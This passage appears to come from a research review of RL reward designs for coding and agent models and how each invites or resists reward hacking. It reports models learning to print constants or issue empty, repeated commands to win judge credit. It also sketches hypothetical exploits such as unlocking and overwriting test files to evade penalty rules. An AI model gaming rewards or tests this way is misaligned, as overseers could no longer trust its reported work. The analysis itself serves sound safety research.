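Sijwali and Saha (2026), by contrast, rewarded early progress heavily in *SecureCodeRL*. They had noticed that about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, often because they computed an answer but didn't output it. Their reward starts at 0.2 for valid syntax, rises to 0.4 if the program runs without an error, and reaches 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests passed.

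A program that ignores the problem and prints "0" therefore gets at least 0.6. Suppose that honest programs always have valid syntax and that the wrong ones pass no tests. A crash then scores 0.4 less than printing "0", and a correct solution scores 0.4 more, so honest programs score higher on average only if they are fully correct more often than they crash. A model that rarely solves anything does better by printing "0". Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw models learn this trick for a reward of only 0.2.

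The full reward is the staged score weighted by 0.6 plus a security score weighted by 0.4. The security scanner flagged no problems in any evaluated program, so even a program that only prints "0" would get 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 out of 1.

The trial was a pilot with 20 problems per model. The best of the three trained versions raised the share of programs with valid syntax from 45% to 60%, and one of its 20 programs passed at least one test. The other two produced valid syntax less often than the model did before reinforcement learning. Sijwali and Saha left a controlled comparison with a binary reward to future work.

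This design makes the first of the four conditions for a stepping stone very easy to meet, since almost any program that runs raises the score. But printing a constant still doesn't lead to a larger exploit.

### The case for binary rewards, and its cost

According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, DeepCoder's developers chose a binary reward because partial rewards could lead to reward hacking. This explains their choice but is not an experimental result. The team's model card, Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, describes the training method in detail but reports no comparison between partial and binary rewards.

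A binary reward stops a trick from meeting the first condition for a stepping stone only if the trick fails at least one test, so the protection depends on the tests. The Decoder's *Deepcoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports that each problem needed at least five tests, and that the reward used the 15 hardest when a problem had many. In their 2025 announcement, Luo, Tan and colleagues add that they kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests. This check matters more for a binary reward than for a pass rate.

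The drawback is that the model learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. In multi-turn experiments by Wang, Wu and colleagues, 60% to 70% of groups under a binary reward had the same reward for every attempt, including groups in which every attempt succeeded. Under VeRPO, the share stayed below 25%.

DeepCoder's developers reduced this drawback by filtering the problems by difficulty before training. Their starting model could also solve 53% of LiveCodeBench problems already, so a binary reward had plenty of successes to reinforce. But filtering could itself reduce hacking, as easier problems did in Wong and colleagues' experiments, so even if DeepCoder cheated very little, its binary reward might not be the reason.

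A two-stage reward that uses pass rates first and a binary reward later also avoids this drawback, but its first stage rewards partial exploits. If a half-finished exploit becomes common in that stage, one rollout that completes it is enough for the binary stage to start reinforcing the full exploit.

### Penalizing bad steps

Another approach is to give no reward for good intermediate steps and a small penalty for bad ones. In *HIPIF*, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way on household and science tasks in text-based simulations. The agent divides each task into subgoals and earns a reward of 10 only for completing the whole task. The agent loses 0.1 for a step if, for example, the step's subgoal mentions no object or place that is present, or the same action gives the same result for the third time within a subgoal.

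Diao and colleagues say that penalizing only clear errors reduces the risk of reward hacking, but they did not measure hacking. They did find that the penalties improved task performance. Without the penalties, their smaller model's success rate fell from 96.1% to 90.3% on the ALFWorld benchmark and by five to eight points on the other two benchmarks.

Intermediate steps can get positive reinforcement even without positive rewards, because the method compares the scores of all the steps in a group. If every attempt fails and 10% of the steps incur the penalty, the penalized steps get an advantage of −3.00 and all the others get +0.33. When half of the steps belong to successful attempts, the standard deviation of the scores is about 5, and a penalty changes an advantage by only 0.02. The penalties therefore have their main effect in groups where every attempt has the same outcome.

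In a group where every attempt fails, unlocking a test file would earn the same +0.33 as reading one. Training would therefore not favor the setup step over ordinary steps, whereas a pass-rate reward favors an edit that makes tests pass. But if honest attempts often get stuck and repeat themselves, an agent that unlocks a file instead would avoid the penalty and score higher. The design thus weakens the first condition, but a partial exploit could still sometimes outscore honest work.

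Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, combined penalties with partial credit. Their software agent first writes a plan, and a language model then divides the agent's work into the stages of the plan. Computer checks and a language-model judge decide whether each stage met its goal. A separate set of rules flags useless steps, such as printing a constant or running the same command three times in a row. The step rewards are:

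| Outcome and step | Judge accepts the stage | Judge rejects the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task failed, step not flagged | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Task failed, step flagged | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Task solved, step not flagged | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task solved, step flagged | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These rewards apply only to groups in which no attempts succeed or at least 75% do. In other groups, every step gets only 1 or −1, depending on the final outcome. Flagged steps never earn a bonus, but where these rewards apply, a failed attempt earns partial credit for each stage the judge accepts.

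This is the only one of these coding trials in which researchers directly observed agents gaming the partial credit. When they removed the penalties but kept the stage rewards, the agent learned to get the judge's approval with empty or repeated commands. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, and the agent solved 49.4% of the tasks on SWE-Bench-Verified, a software benchmark, instead of 56.0%. With the penalties, this behavior almost disappeared.

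The result shows that partial credit from a judge can reinforce small cheating moves and that specific penalties can suppress them, but it doesn't show one such move leading to the next. The empty commands earned credit by themselves, and they mostly filled up the agent's limited context. Wang, Friedland and colleagues did not report how often agents repeated commands when trained on outcomes alone, so it is unknown how much the stage rewards contributed to the repetition.

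In failed attempts, the penalty doesn't fully cancel the benefit of fooling the judge. A flagged step in an accepted stage gets −1.0, while a step in a rejected stage gets −1.2. The rules also cover only a fixed list of patterns. Unlocking a test file and then overwriting it would match none of them, and would earn partial credit without a penalty if it persuaded the judge that a stage was complete.

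### Changing the criteria at every step

A rubric reward normally uses the same criteria throughout training, so a trick that satisfies one of them earns points every time. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. It scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using 16 answers per question. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks, using the full rubrics. For the largest model, the stronger judge's scores were:

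| Criteria removed | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, but scores fell less afterwards with dropout. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of the criteria removed. Dropout also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected. This share measures undeserved credit, which most of the coding trials did not measure, but the evidence comes from single responses rather than multi-step exploits.

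Dropout makes the reward for a partial exploit unreliable but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an answer differs from the other 15 only in satisfying one extra criterion by a trick. With the full rubric, its advantage is 3.87. With half of the criteria removed, its advantage is still 3.87 about half of the time and zero otherwise. An answer that is better on many criteria usually keeps its lead whichever ones remain, so dropout hinders narrow tricks more than broad improvement.

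If each step of a four-step exploit satisfies its own criterion, the wait for each rewarded step would rise from 50 rollouts to 100, and the whole search would take about 400 rollouts instead of 200. That is still far fewer than under a binary reward, which fits the slower but continuing decline in the scores.

In medicine, removing as much as 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than using the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The researchers also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. Its late score was 27.0, also below the full rubric's 28.2. They suggest that such weights put the most pressure on the criteria the model is learning to game, a risk that VeRPO's changing test weights may share.

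Overlapping criteria also weaken the protection. If three criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being removed, a trick that satisfies all three still earns credit in 87.5% of training steps. Removing similar criteria together cuts this to 50%. In the experiments, this version further raised the stronger judge's scores late in training, in both subjects and at every model size.
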